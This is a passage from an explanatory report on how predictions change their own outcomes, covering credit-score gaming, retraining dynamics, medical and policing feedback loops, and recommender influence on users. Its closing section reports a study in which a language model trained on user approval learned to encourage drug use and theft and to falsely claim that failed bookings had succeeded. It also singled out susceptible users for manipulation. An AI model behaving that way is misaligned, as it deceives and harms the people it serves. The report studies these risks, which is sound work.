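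In the new data, the inflated behaviour mostly reflects who is good at gaming, so refitting reduces its weight to almost nothing. The new rule relies on the other two behaviours, so people change those instead, and the error is still 1,491. Nobody now has a reason to inflate the first behaviour, so it looks informative again. The next refit restores its weight to 3.01, and the error rises to 4,215. The weights were still swinging after a thousand refits. A company that checked each rule only against the data used to fit it would see errors of about 2 or less in the rounds the paper reports. The rule designed to allow for gaming had an error of 7.27 on undisturbed data and 6.86 in use.

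Fitting on all past data, instead of just the latest round, reduces the swings. In a simulation with somewhat different numbers, Björkegren and colleagues found that the error fell from 3,961 to 626 after one refit and to 8 after two. After a hundred refits it was 2.1, close to the 1.9 of the redesigned rule. The largest errors came in the first two rounds, but a lender could still lose a lot of money in that time.

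The researchers chose the numbers in both simulations to show how badly things can go. The results were milder with the costs measured in Kenya. Refitting nearly matched the redesigned rule after about four rounds. It then became slightly worse at predicting income, and for intelligence scores it eventually did worse than the original rule.

### Gaming, improvement and conformity

The experiment shows two of the three things needed for conformity. People changed how they used their phones, and the rules must have caused the change because the researchers assigned them at random. The third is a better fit afterwards, but in the main comparison the standard rules fitted worse, which is counter-performativity.

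The design left little room for people to improve what the rule was meant to measure. The income figures came from a survey at the start, and making 14 more calls in a week doesn't turn anyone into a high earner. Borrowers, by contrast, can change whether they repay. Participants could also keep their cash, whereas borrowers have to pay back a loan, which makes it worth less to them than a gift of the same size. But a borrower can use a higher credit limit again and again. The experiment is therefore better evidence about which phone records are easy to alter than about how much trouble people would take to get credit, and it can't show whether scoring makes borrowers repay.

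Gaming can also make a model fit better, and so produce conformity. Suppose a high earner normally makes 30 calls a week and a low earner makes 28. If the high earner adds ten calls and the low earner adds five, the gap grows from two to seven, and the rule distinguishes them more easily. If the high earner adds five and the low earner adds ten, the order reverses. Gaming improved the fit in a simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, where people with higher outcomes also found it easier to change their behaviour. The economist Michael Spence made a similar argument about education in 1973: a qualification can reveal ability if able people find it easier to obtain, even if they learn nothing useful.

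Computer scientists study responses like these under the name "strategic classification", the title of a 2016 paper by Moritz Hardt and three colleagues. In their model, an institution announces a rule, and people then alter their features, at some cost, to get a better result. These changes don't affect what the institution wants to know about them, so every change is gaming. According to Björkegren and colleagues' summary of the main results, no known method can quickly find a nearly optimal rule in every case, but an efficient method exists for certain kinds of cost. The costs assumed in the Kenyan experiment are of this kind.

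Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, also computer scientists, considered how people's efforts to raise their scores can be useful. A student who wants a better exam mark, for example, may study and so learn more. Björkegren and colleagues note that using only features that affect the outcome can turn gaming into productive effort, but may make the rule less accurate. They left productive effort out of their own model.

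Extending the response formula shows why it matters which way of raising a score is easiest. Suppose a lender's rule makes each regular deposit worth 8 shillings to a borrower. The borrower can save new money, with a cost constant of 4, or withdraw old savings and redeposit them, with a cost constant of 1. The formula gives two deposits from new savings (8/4) and eight from recycled money (8/1). If the lender starts checking where deposits come from, and this raises the cost constant for recycling to 8, the borrower still makes two deposits from new savings but only one from recycled money. Total deposits fall from ten to three, while the share from new savings rises from a fifth to two thirds.

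A model can become less accurate even when borrowers really do become safer. Suppose that in past records each extra deposit went with a 3-percentage-point lower chance of default, mainly because people with steady jobs made more deposits. If saving itself reduces the chance by only 1 point per deposit, a borrower who makes two more deposits lowers the real risk by 2 points but the model's estimate by 6. An estimate that was accurate before would now be 4 points too low.

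## How a prediction changes its own outcome, and what retraining does

Participants in the Kenyan experiment made predictions less accurate by changing how they used their phones. A prediction can also change its own outcome when the person it describes does nothing. The bank raised its riskier customers' chance of default by charging them more, whether or not they had heard of the score.

A prediction changes its own outcome through the decision based on it. A model gives someone a score, and an institution uses the score to set a price, a limit or a treatment, which affects what happens to that person. The institution records what happened, and developers treat the record as the truth when they test the model or train the next one. But a record that a borrower defaulted doesn't show whether they would have repaid a cheaper loan.

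A self-fulfilling prediction makes the predicted outcome more likely, and a self-negating one makes it less likely. The direction depends on what people do with the prediction. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) notes that doctors give cholesterol-lowering drugs to patients with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, which makes a heart attack less likely. When ventilators are scarce, however, doctors may keep them for patients who are expected to do well. Patients with a poor predicted outcome then do worse than they would have on a ventilator.

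A self-negating forecast, like the hospital model's prediction of readmissions, can look like a failure because people acted on it. *Performative paternalism* discusses the epidemic models that governments used to plan hospital capacity during the COVID-19 pandemic. If an alarming forecast persuades people to keep their distance, hospitals need fewer beds than the model predicted.

### When nobody learns the outcome

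Some outcomes are never recorded, and Fybish and Susnjak classify this as a separate kind of feedback. A lender that refuses a loan affects which cases enter the data, though the applicant may be just as able to repay as before. Raising the price of a loan instead affects what happens in a case that does enter the data.

A lender sees whether people repay only if it lends to them, so it can discover that it wrongly approved a group but not that it wrongly refused one. Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 20%. Its model gives shopkeepers a 10% risk and market traders a 30% risk, but the true figures are the other way round. Shopkeepers get loans and 30% of them default, so the next version of the model raises their risk and the lender starts refusing them. Traders get no loans, so the lender gets no new data to correct their estimate. It can collect that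 data by making tiny loans to doubtful applicants, like Moonshot's in Nairobi, but it has to accept some defaults.

In medicine, acting on a prediction can change the outcome and make it impossible to check whether the prediction was right. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) discusses the withdrawal of life support from coma patients with a poor prognosis. Once a patient has died, nobody can find out whether they would have recovered. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* points out that some of these patients would have died anyway, and for them the prediction changed only how they died. Doctors can't tell these patients from those who would have lived, so they can't learn from either group.

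Such a rule can also stay in place after the facts behind it have changed. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that uses a model to decide who gets ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Doctors don't offer it to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%, a group that includes certain stem-cell transplant patients. Without the treatment, even fewer of them survive. If ECMO later improves enough to save many of them, the hospital's records won't show it, because none of these patients receive it.

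### Stable models and optimal models

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace the question of whether a published forecast can come true to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change what people did and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that such a forecast can still come true.

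Suppose a candidate would win 55% of the vote if the published forecast were 50%, and each further point in the forecast adds a fifth of a point to the vote as voters join the likely winner. A forecast of 55% then produces a vote of 56%, but a forecast of 56.25% produces exactly 56.25%. At least one forecast matches its own result if the result never jumps when the forecast changes slightly. At a forecast of 0% the result can't be lower than the forecast, and at 100% it can't be higher, so the two must be equal somewhere in that range.

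The economists considered a single public number. A machine-learning model makes many predictions from one set of rules, and it may get some wrong even if nobody acts on them. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to such models. In the paper, θ stands for the model's settings, such as the weights in a scoring rule, and *D*(θ) stands for the data that appear when people use the model with those settings. *D*, the "distribution map", covers both the mix of cases and their outcomes. In the basic theory, the same model always produces the same data, whatever came before it.

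Let Risk(θ, *D*) be the average loss, a numerical penalty for error, when model θ makes predictions on data *D*. A performatively stable model θ<sub>S</sub> is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces:

θ<sub>S</sub> minimises Risk(θ, *D*(θ<sub>S</sub>)).

A performatively optimal model θ<sub>O</sub> has the lowest loss when every model is judged on the data that it would itself produce:

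θ<sub>O</sub> minimises Risk(θ, *D*(θ)).

The difference is that the data stay fixed in the first comparison and change with the model in the second. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues illustrate it with a biased coin. Each coin carries a mark *x*, which is +1 or −1, and the model predicts a chance of heads of ½ + θ*x*. The true chance is

½ + μ*x* + εθ*x*,

where μ is the bias the coin would have anyway and ε is the strength of the model's influence. With squared error as the loss, the stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

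With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.25, a coin marked +1 would land heads 60% of the time if the model had no influence. The stable model predicts 63.3%, which matches how often the coin then lands heads. The optimal model predicts 70%, but the coin lands heads only 65% of the time. The optimal model still has the lower average squared error, 0.230 against 0.232, because its exaggerated prediction makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

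An ordinary test would not reveal this advantage. On flips collected while the stable model was in use, the exaggerating model has an error of 0.237, so it looks worse. A developer can check that a model is stable by gathering new data, refitting, and seeing whether the model changes, but checking that it is optimal would require knowing what data every other model would have produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data collected under a stable model give no reason to doubt it.

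### When retraining settles down

Retraining means refitting a model on data gathered after an earlier version's deployment, as in the simulations by Björkegren and colleagues. In the simplest case, each new model is the best fit to the data that the last one produced. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues prove that this process converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/*L*.

Here ε limits how far the data can move when the model's settings move by one unit. The number γ describes how sharply the loss curves upward around the best settings, and *L* limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the settings or the data change. (The paper uses β for *L*, but this report uses β for feedback strength.) Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most ε*L*/γ. If that ratio is one half, ten rounds reduce the distance to less than a thousandth of its original size.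 For squared error on a single average, γ and *L* are equal, so the condition is that the outcome moves by less than one unit when the prediction moves by one.

If the condition holds, the loss changes smoothly with the data, and the feedback is weak, stable models are close to optimal ones. If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. For example, when the loss is linear, the fitted model can alternate forever between its two most extreme settings, no matter how weak the feedback is.

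Cutoffs can also make it impossible for any prediction to come true. For example, if an outcome is 1 when the prediction is at or below one half and 0 when it is above, repeated retraining makes the prediction alternate between 0 and 1 forever. Institutions often act on cutoffs, such as when a school helps only students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a certain level.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid this problem by choosing at random among past models instead of relying on one. Their result covers any updating method whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight, and it needs no assumption about how people respond. For squared error, fitting to all past data is one such method. In the cutoff example, it produces the predictions 0, 1, ½, ⅔, ½, ⅗ and so on, which approach one half.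 A model picked at random from a long run of these does nearly as well as any fixed model on all the data the run produced. But the predictions remain poor, because they stay near one half while the outcome is always 0 or 1.

### What repeated retraining finds

Most of these convergence results require the model's influence to be weak. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, considers what happens when it is strong. In the basic version, the expected outcome is

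α*f*<sup>∗</sup> + β*f*,

where *f* is the prediction in use and *f*<sup>∗</sup> is the stable signal, the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the deployed model. The number α is the weight of the stable signal, and β is the feedback strength, meaning how far the outcome moves when the prediction moves by one unit.

Hardt's example is a platform that predicts how long people will watch a video and prominently displays videos with high predictions. The stable signal could be the video's quality. Let α be 0.2 and β be 0.8, and suppose *f*<sup>∗</sup> is 10 minutes for one video. If the first model predicts 0, the platform doesn't promote the video and people watch for 0.2 × 10 = 2 minutes. The retrained model predicts 2 minutes, the platform promotes the video a little, and people watch for 2 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 minutes. The next model predicts 3.6, and people watch for 4.88.

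As multiples of *f*<sup>∗</sup>, the successive predictions are 0, 0.2, 0.36 and 0.488. After ten rounds they reach 0.89, and after twenty 0.99. When β is between −1 and 1, they approach

α*f*<sup>∗</sup>/(1 − β),

which in this case is 0.2/0.2 = 1 times *f*<sup>∗</sup>, or 10 minutes.

At that point the model predicts 10 minutes and people watch for 10 minutes on average. Two of those minutes come from the video's quality and eight from the platform acting on the prediction. A test on fresh data would find no average error. If the platform stopped using the predictions, people would go back to watching for 2 minutes, and the same model would be wrong by a factor of five. A good fit after deployment therefore doesn't show that a model would be accurate if nobody acted on its predictions.

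This meets all three conditions for conformity. Viewing changed, deployment caused the change, and the final model fits the resulting data far better than it would have fitted viewing without the model's influence. The model also learned, because each new version moved its prediction towards what people were watching. The prediction rose from 0 to 10, while viewing rose from 2 to 10.

With other values of β, the process looks quite different:

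| Feedback strength β | Successive predictions, as multiples of *f*<sup>∗</sup>, with α = 0.2 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0, 0.20, 0.36, 0.49 | rises to 1 |
| 1.2 | 0, 0.20, 0.44, 0.73 | grows without limit |
| −0.5 | 0, 0.20, 0.10, 0.15 | settles at 0.13 |
| −1 | 0, 0.20, 0, 0.20 | alternates for ever |

Negative values describe self-negating predictions, such as a traffic forecast that sends drivers onto a road it predicted would be clear. The predictions settle if people respond weakly enough and otherwise swing back and forth.

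Regularisation can control strong feedback. It means adding a penalty for large values when fitting a model, and developers normally use it to stop a model from picking up accidental patterns in its training data. If the penalty is δ times the squared prediction, each retrained prediction is smaller by a factor of 1 + δ, and the limit becomes

α*f*<sup>∗</sup>/(1 + δ − β),

provided that β lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. For β = 1.2, a penalty of δ = 0.5 stops the runaway growth, and predictions settle at two thirds of *f*<sup>∗</sup>. The outcome at that point is equal to *f*<sup>∗</sup>, so every prediction is a third too low. The developer has given up accurate numbers in return for a process that settles.

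The order of the predictions is still right. If every video has the same α and β, the model ends up ranking videos by *f*<sup>∗</sup>, even though most of the viewing comes from promotion. Hardt concludes that if a click is 90% display ranking and 10% item quality, repeated retraining will eventually settle on quality. This goes against a common worry, that a strong feedback loop must lock in whatever the first model happened to favour. (The same paper applies the idea to language models trained partly on their own output, and shows how to estimate β from successive retrainings.)

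The reassurance depends on the feedback being equally strong for everything the model scores. Hardt shows that the ranking can go wrong when it isn't. Suppose that, without any influence from the model, one video would hold viewers for 2 minutes and another for 1 minute, and that their feedback strengths are 0.5 and 0.8. Retraining takes the first to 2/(1 − 0.5) = 4 minutes and the second to 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 minutes. The worse video ranks higher because its audience responds more to promotion, and the data will keep matching that ranking.

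The theory also assumes that every kind of case continues to appear in the data, although some may become rarer. A lender that refuses a whole group of applicants breaks this assumption, and it can't learn anything about those applicants by retraining. A stable signal would also include any prejudice that affects outcomes in the same way whichever model is in use, so it isn't necessarily a measure of merit or quality.

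### How much the price of a loan affects default

Whether this matters for lending depends on the size of β. Comparing customers who pay high and low interest rates can't measure β, because banks charge more to people they already consider risky. *Contract Terms, Employment Shocks, and Default in Credit Cards* (Castellanos, Jiménez-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) analyses an experiment in which a large Mexican bank randomly assigned 144,000 existing holders of one credit card to annual rates of 15%, 25%, 35% or 45%, and to minimum monthly payments of 5% or 10%, for 26 months from March 2007. The card was aimed at people with little or no credit history.

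About 19% of the cardholders defaulted during the experiment. Charging 15% interest instead of 45% reduced default by 2.5 percentage points. This was a smaller effect than in earlier comparable studies and much smaller than specialists expected. Regulators at Mexico's central bank had predicted a fall of 8.6 points on average, and a panel of other experts had predicted 5.

These results allow a rough estimate of β. If a lender adds one percentage point of interest for each extra point of predicted default, and the Mexican effect is the same at every interest rate, then β is about 2.5/30, or 0.08. By Hardt's formula, repeated retraining would raise predictions about 9% above their level without feedback, so a borrower with a 20% risk would be given a prediction of about 22%. For higher rates to push default from 30% to 40%, as at the hypothetical bank, price differences would have to be much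 larger or customers much more sensitive to them.

Among the newest cardholders, interest rates had no effect on default, although these customers defaulted about twice as often as those who had been with the bank for at least two years. Losing a job raised the probability of default over the next 18 months by 7.6 percentage points, about seven times as much as the 30-point difference in interest rates did over the same length of time. Castellanos and colleagues found that lower interest, lower minimum payments and job loss had similar effects on default per peso gained or lost, and suggest that the interest rate had a smaller effect than job loss because it involved less money.

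The experiment tested only one step between score and outcome. The bank didn't set rates by score, and everyone in the experiment already had a card. Refusing credit, or reporting a small debt to a credit bureau, could harm a borrower more than a higher rate does.

### Medical models that look better because patients do worse

Van Amsterdam and colleagues study medical models, where the decision could have a much larger effect. Their main example is radiotherapy for patients with advanced cancer. A hospital that used to treat everyone wants to spare some patients the side effects, so it builds a model to predict who will survive for six months and treats only those with a good chance of doing so. The model predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. But these tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients whom radiotherapy would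 help most.

Some invented figures show how the model can then appear to improve:

| | Slow-growing tumour | Fast-growing tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Survive six months with radiotherapy | 60% | 40% |
| Survive six months without it | 55% | 20% |

Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind. While the hospital treats everyone, 100 of the 200 survive, and the model correctly predicts a 40% chance of survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and 60% for the others. The hospital then decides to treat only patients with a predicted chance above 50%. Survival among the patients with fast-growing tumours falls to 20%, so 20 more of them die. Yet the model's AUC, the ranking measure used to calculate the lenders' Gini, rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the survival gap between the two groups has widened.

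Checking the probabilities would reveal a problem, because the model still predicts 40% survival for a group in which 20% now survive. But if developers retrain the model, it predicts 20%, which matches the records and leads to the same decisions and the same deaths. The retrained model is performatively stable, and neither its ranking nor its probabilities reveal the harm.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model whose probabilities are right both before and after deployment has had no useful effect on treatment. Either doctors treat everyone as they did before, or they changed treatment only where that made no difference. A hospital that requires the probabilities to stay right after deployment therefore rules out every model that would help its patients. A change in AUC is also hard to interpret by itself. If a hospital that had treated no one began treating patients with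 a good predicted outcome, a rise in AUC would mean that those patients were doing better.

The proofs cover a simple situation, with two types of patient and an earlier policy of treating everyone or no one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues simulated other combinations of treatment effects and found that harmful models could gain more than 0.1 in AUC even when those effects were not unusually strong. Their results establish that ordinary tests can miss this kind of harm, but they used no patient records, so they could not estimate how often hospitals cause it.

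### When police patrols change the crime figures

Predictive policing can be self-negating and self-fulfilling at the same time. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues note that crime predictions affect where police go, and that police may deter crime there, which would make the predictions less accurate about actual crime. But officers can also record more offences where they spend more time, and since the software usually learns from police records, those extra offences can make its predictions look correct.

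Suppose two districts each have 100 offences a month, and police patrol the first heavily because the software ranks it as riskier. The patrols deter ten offences, and officers record 60% of the remaining 90, which is 54. The second district still has 100 offences, but officers record only 40 of them. The first district now has less crime but more recorded crime, so the retrained software sends the patrols back to it.

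Hardt also lists policing among the areas where such loops arise, but both papers use it as an illustration and don't measure the effect in a real city. To measure it, researchers would need a count of crime that doesn't depend on patrols, such as one from a survey of residents.

### A dropout warning that was meant to prove itself wrong

Wisconsin set out to make self-negating predictions. From 2012 to 2023, its education department used a statistical model to estimate each middle-school student's chance of graduating from high school on time, and labelled the student low, moderate or high risk. If schools gave extra help to students labelled high risk, more of them should have graduated on time than the model predicted.

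*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) studied about 215,000 students whose later results were known. The risk scores ranked students fairly well (AUC 0.80). Nearly 97% of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk students and fewer than 70% of high-risk students.

The researchers used a regression discontinuity design to test whether the labels had any effect. The software assigned labels by score cutoffs, so students just on either side of a cutoff had almost the same score but different labels. Any sudden difference in their graduation rates probably comes from the label. Among 1,888 students close to the cutoff between moderate and high risk, the high-risk label raised the chance of graduating by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2 to 11.6). At the cutoff between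 low and moderate risk, the estimate was 2.2 points. Both confidence intervals include zero.

An effect of 4.8 points would be valuable, since it is about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the data are also compatible with no effect. Farina and Perdomo cite the study as evidence that graduation jumps at the cutoff, which is more than the interval supports. The comparison also can't measure the whole system's effect, because schools could see the scores of students on both sides of the cutoff.

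The weak point may have been how schools used the scores to make decisions. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the department gave schools no set instructions for acting on the scores, and that nobody systematically recorded what help students received. An earlier federal trial randomly assigned about half of 73 schools to adopt a similar warning system. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues report that a year later those schools had slightly less chronic absence but no measurable change in suspensions or low grades.

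The Wisconsin scores were also much too pessimistic, probably mostly because of ordinary error in the model rather than because the warnings worked. Among White students with a predicted chance of graduating of about 35%, for example, around 80% graduated, a gap of 45 points. Even the top of the interval for the high-risk label's effect is below 12 points. The label could have mattered more for students far from the cutoff, but hardly by enough to explain such a large gap.

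Graduation in Wisconsin also depends heavily on factors that labeling a student doesn't change. Five schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues found that adding each student's test scores, absences and disciplinary record to information about schools and districts only slightly improved predictions of who would drop out. They argue that the state could have directed help just as well by choosing schools instead of scoring students.

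## Whether recommenders and chatbots make users easier to predict

A recommender, the software that chooses which posts, videos or articles a person sees next, acts on its own predictions many times a day, whereas in Wisconsin someone at a school had to decide what to do about each student's risk score. Developers keep retraining the recommender on the clicks that follow. In Hardt's example of this feedback loop, promotion changed how long people watched a video. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that the loop can also change what people want.

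Platforms often train recommenders to maximise clicks. Russell argues that changing users' preferences "so that they become more predictable" gets more clicks than showing them what they already like, because the recommender can then show them items they are almost certain to click. For example, if someone's mood decides whether they want football or politics, the recommender will often choose the wrong headline, but it will nearly always choose the right one if they come to care only about politics. Russell adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and he blames these algorithms for the resurgence of fascism, among other things.

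The argument assumes that changing users would raise a recommender's score, that training leads the recommender to change them, and that real users have become more predictable as a result. zdgroff (2021), in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, a forum post that quotes Russell's passage, accepts that this could happen in a sophisticated enough system but doubts that it is happening now. zdgroff suggests that any gain from making users more predictable would be tiny compared with the gain from showing people what they would click on anyway. A commenter, reallyeli, offered a simpler explanation: people click on extreme content, so the algorithm shows it to them, and they become more extreme. Training would then probably favour the same algorithm even if extreme views didn't make anyone easier to predict.

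### When training rewards changing the user

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies systems that can score better by changing their own inputs. A news recommender scored on accuracy can improve by getting better at predicting clicks, by driving away readers who are hard to predict, or by changing what readers are interested in. The paper calls an incentive "present" if a behaviour would raise the score, "revealed" if the training method would detect it given enough capacity and experience, and "pursued" if the trained system behaves that way. Short-sighted training is supposed to hide the incentive to change users, because a recommender that gets credit only for the next click isn't rewarded for making next month's clicks easier to predict.

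Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which a learner either cooperates or defects in each round. Cooperating lowers the current round's score by half a point and raises the next round's by one point. Always cooperating averages 0 points a round, compared with −½ for always defecting. Because the training rewarded only the current round, the learner should have defected, and with ordinary training it nearly always did.

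Many learners began to cooperate when the researchers added population-based training, even though the reward within each round stayed the same. This common method runs many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly alters settings such as the speed of learning. Learners that had happened to cooperate in earlier rounds were earning points from that cooperation when the method compared them, so it copied them. Cooperation was more common with larger populations and more frequent copying.

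Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, sometimes failed without any such addition, so short-sighted training doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. It usually repeated its previous action, so when it cooperated it was usually also collecting the point for cooperating the round before, and it mistakenly credited that point to the current round.

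One remedy is to keep moving learners between copies of the game, so that a different learner gets the benefit of cooperating. This returned cooperation almost to its ordinary level, but it did not work well in a simulated news site. There, showing an article always increased a reader's interest in its topic, and readers who liked the top article came back more often. Population-based training reached high accuracy sooner and changed both the readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. Krueger and colleagues programmed these reader reactions into the simulation, so it shows that changing the training method can speed up the shift, but not that real readers react this way.

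Some platforms deliberately train recommenders to maximise engagement over a long period. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2022) used simulated users to compare this with training for immediate engagement. They represented each user's preference and each item as a direction in degrees. Users chose more consistently when their preference was near 80° and especially near 270°. If one of two equally common items suits a user better by one unit, the user picks it 73% of the time at the consistency setting used for 80°, and 98% of the time at the setting for 270°. All the users started near 130°, and their preferences drifted towards whatever they expected the recommender to satisfy.

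| How the score judges what users chose | Short-sighted training | Long-horizon training | Long-horizon training with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| By their preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By their starting preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| By the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Long-horizon training produced the most engagement, but users gained nothing, by their original standards, from what they ended up choosing. Short-sighted training moved preferences in the same direction, but less far. The researchers trained the penalised version by giving equal weight to the scores in all three rows. This version stayed much closer to what users had wanted at the start, but produced about 30% less engagement.

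A platform can't look up its users' preferences in this way, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from past choices and forecast how an untried recommender would change them. The forecasts ranked penalised and unpenalised recommenders in the right order but scored the unpenalised ones too high. One unpenalised recommender had a forecast total of 7.17 across the three measures, but its true total was 3.36.

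This is the clearest demonstration of Russell's mechanism, but the researchers designed the simulation so that more predictable users would give more engagement. They acknowledge that this may not hold in real settings, and that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation of preferences occurs in practice. The comparison with random recommendations is also cautious, because it can penalise a recommender for introducing someone to a subject they are glad to have discovered.

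Users' tastes can shift to fit a recommender even if it doesn't plan ahead. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) assumes that people's tastes move towards content they like and away from content they dislike. A person's affinity for an item is cos *a*, which runs from −1 to 1. Each showing divides tan *a*, the ratio of the person's other tastes to their taste for the item, by 1 + η, where η is how impressionable the person is. With η at 0.5, someone who starts with a slight liking of 0.2 reaches 0.84 after five showings and 0.996 after ten. A recommender that kept showing almost any mildly agreeable item would therefore soon seem to match the user's tastes very well.

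That would be conformity, since the person's tastes would have moved to match the recommendation. But the model leaves out boredom, and Dean and Morgenstern cite evidence that people quickly tire of very similar content. They also show that, with enough variety to choose from, a recommender can serve content people like while keeping their tastes roughly where they were. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) finds in theory that aggressive recommendation narrows what people prefer. It cites work from 2014 in which film recommendations became narrower over time, although the people who followed them had a positive experience. The narrower recommendations don't show that viewers' tastes narrowed too.

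### What happened when researchers changed people's feeds

What people watch on YouTube depends on both their own choices and the recommendations they get. To separate the two, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) used automated accounts in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. Each set of four accounts watched the same 60 videos from a real person's history, so that YouTube had the same information about each account. One account then watched the next 60 videos in that history. The other three each followed a fixed rule, choosing the top sidebar recommendation, a random sidebar recommendation, or a random homepage recommendation. The researchers did this for 125 histories, many from the small group of people who watch far-right channels heavily.

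The accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real people had. The gap was small for people who mostly watched centrist channels and largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. In another test, accounts with a history of watching far-right videos switched to moderate ones. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, though they lasted longer on the homepage. The effect of YouTube's recommendations on partisan viewing appears to have been neutral or moderating, at least since YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019.

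This is good evidence that YouTube doesn't push a typical viewer to extremes, but it is weaker evidence about Russell's claim. Hosseinmardi and colleagues measured the partisanship of videos, not how well YouTube predicted anyone's choices. The automated accounts also had no tastes to change. Finally, the researchers treated a real person's recorded choices as that person's own preference, although years of earlier recommendations may have influenced those choices.

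Experiments that randomly assign people to different feeds can detect whether the feeds change them. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid American users of X (formerly Twitter) to use either its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people finished the study. Among those who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one moved an overall index of political opinions 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Switching also made them 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively.

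Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who already used it. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this is because the algorithm leads people to follow conservative activists, whom they continue to follow afterwards. If so, experiments that only switch an algorithm off could miss a lasting effect of having switched it on. That may help explain why a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 found no political effect from chronological feeds. (People who had chosen X's chronological feed may also differ from those who kept the default, so the contrast between the two groups isn't itself randomised.)

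The X experiment measured changes in opinion. It found no significant effect on party loyalty or on affective polarisation, which is the difference between how warmly people feel towards their own party and the other one. Someone who follows more activists might become easier to predict, but the experiment did not test this.

Affective polarisation did fall in a larger experiment. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to alter the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of American volunteers around the 2024 election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to their ordinary feeds or to one of five alternatives, such as feeds that promoted constructive posts or added news from reliable sources. Over about six months, the alternatives together reduced polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap in warmth between the parties shrank by about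 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, roughly the amount it has been growing every two and a half years in the United States. An earlier ten-day experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, which moved polarising posts lower in X's feed, had reduced the gap by 2.1 points.

If polarised users are more valuable to platforms, as Russell's argument implies, reducing polarisation should also reduce use. People whose feeds were altered spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. Time spent is only a rough guide, because the alterations also changed how pleasant and interesting the feeds were. Stray and colleagues could alter only desktop feeds, and they expect a change made for every user to have a larger effect because the people who write posts would adapt too.

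The simpler explanation, that recommenders amplify whatever gets a reaction, has some experimental support. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which a ranking that combined personalisation with rewards for engagement increased audience polarisation and the consumption of ideologically extreme content. The experiment measured what people consumed and how polarised they were, both of which can change without anyone becoming more predictable.

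None of these experiments tested predictability directly, and *Limits of Predictability in Top-N Recommendation* (2023) says that "only a tiny amount of work" has examined the predictability of recommender systems. zdgroff proposed a suitable test, in which one group uses a recommender and another is kept away from it, then both are put in the same environment to see whose choices are easier to predict. Even then, a difference might only mean that the recommender had told people about new things, such as a channel they now follow, without changing what they wanted.

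### Chatbots that learn from users' approval

Chatbot developers can collect free training data by asking users to rate replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on ratings from simulated users. The same model generated those ratings in all but one of the settings. Within a few rounds of training, the model encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal, and told others that failed flight bookings had succeeded. When only 2% of the simulated users in therapy-like conversations were susceptible to manipulation, it identified them from clues in their background and gave everyone else normal advice.

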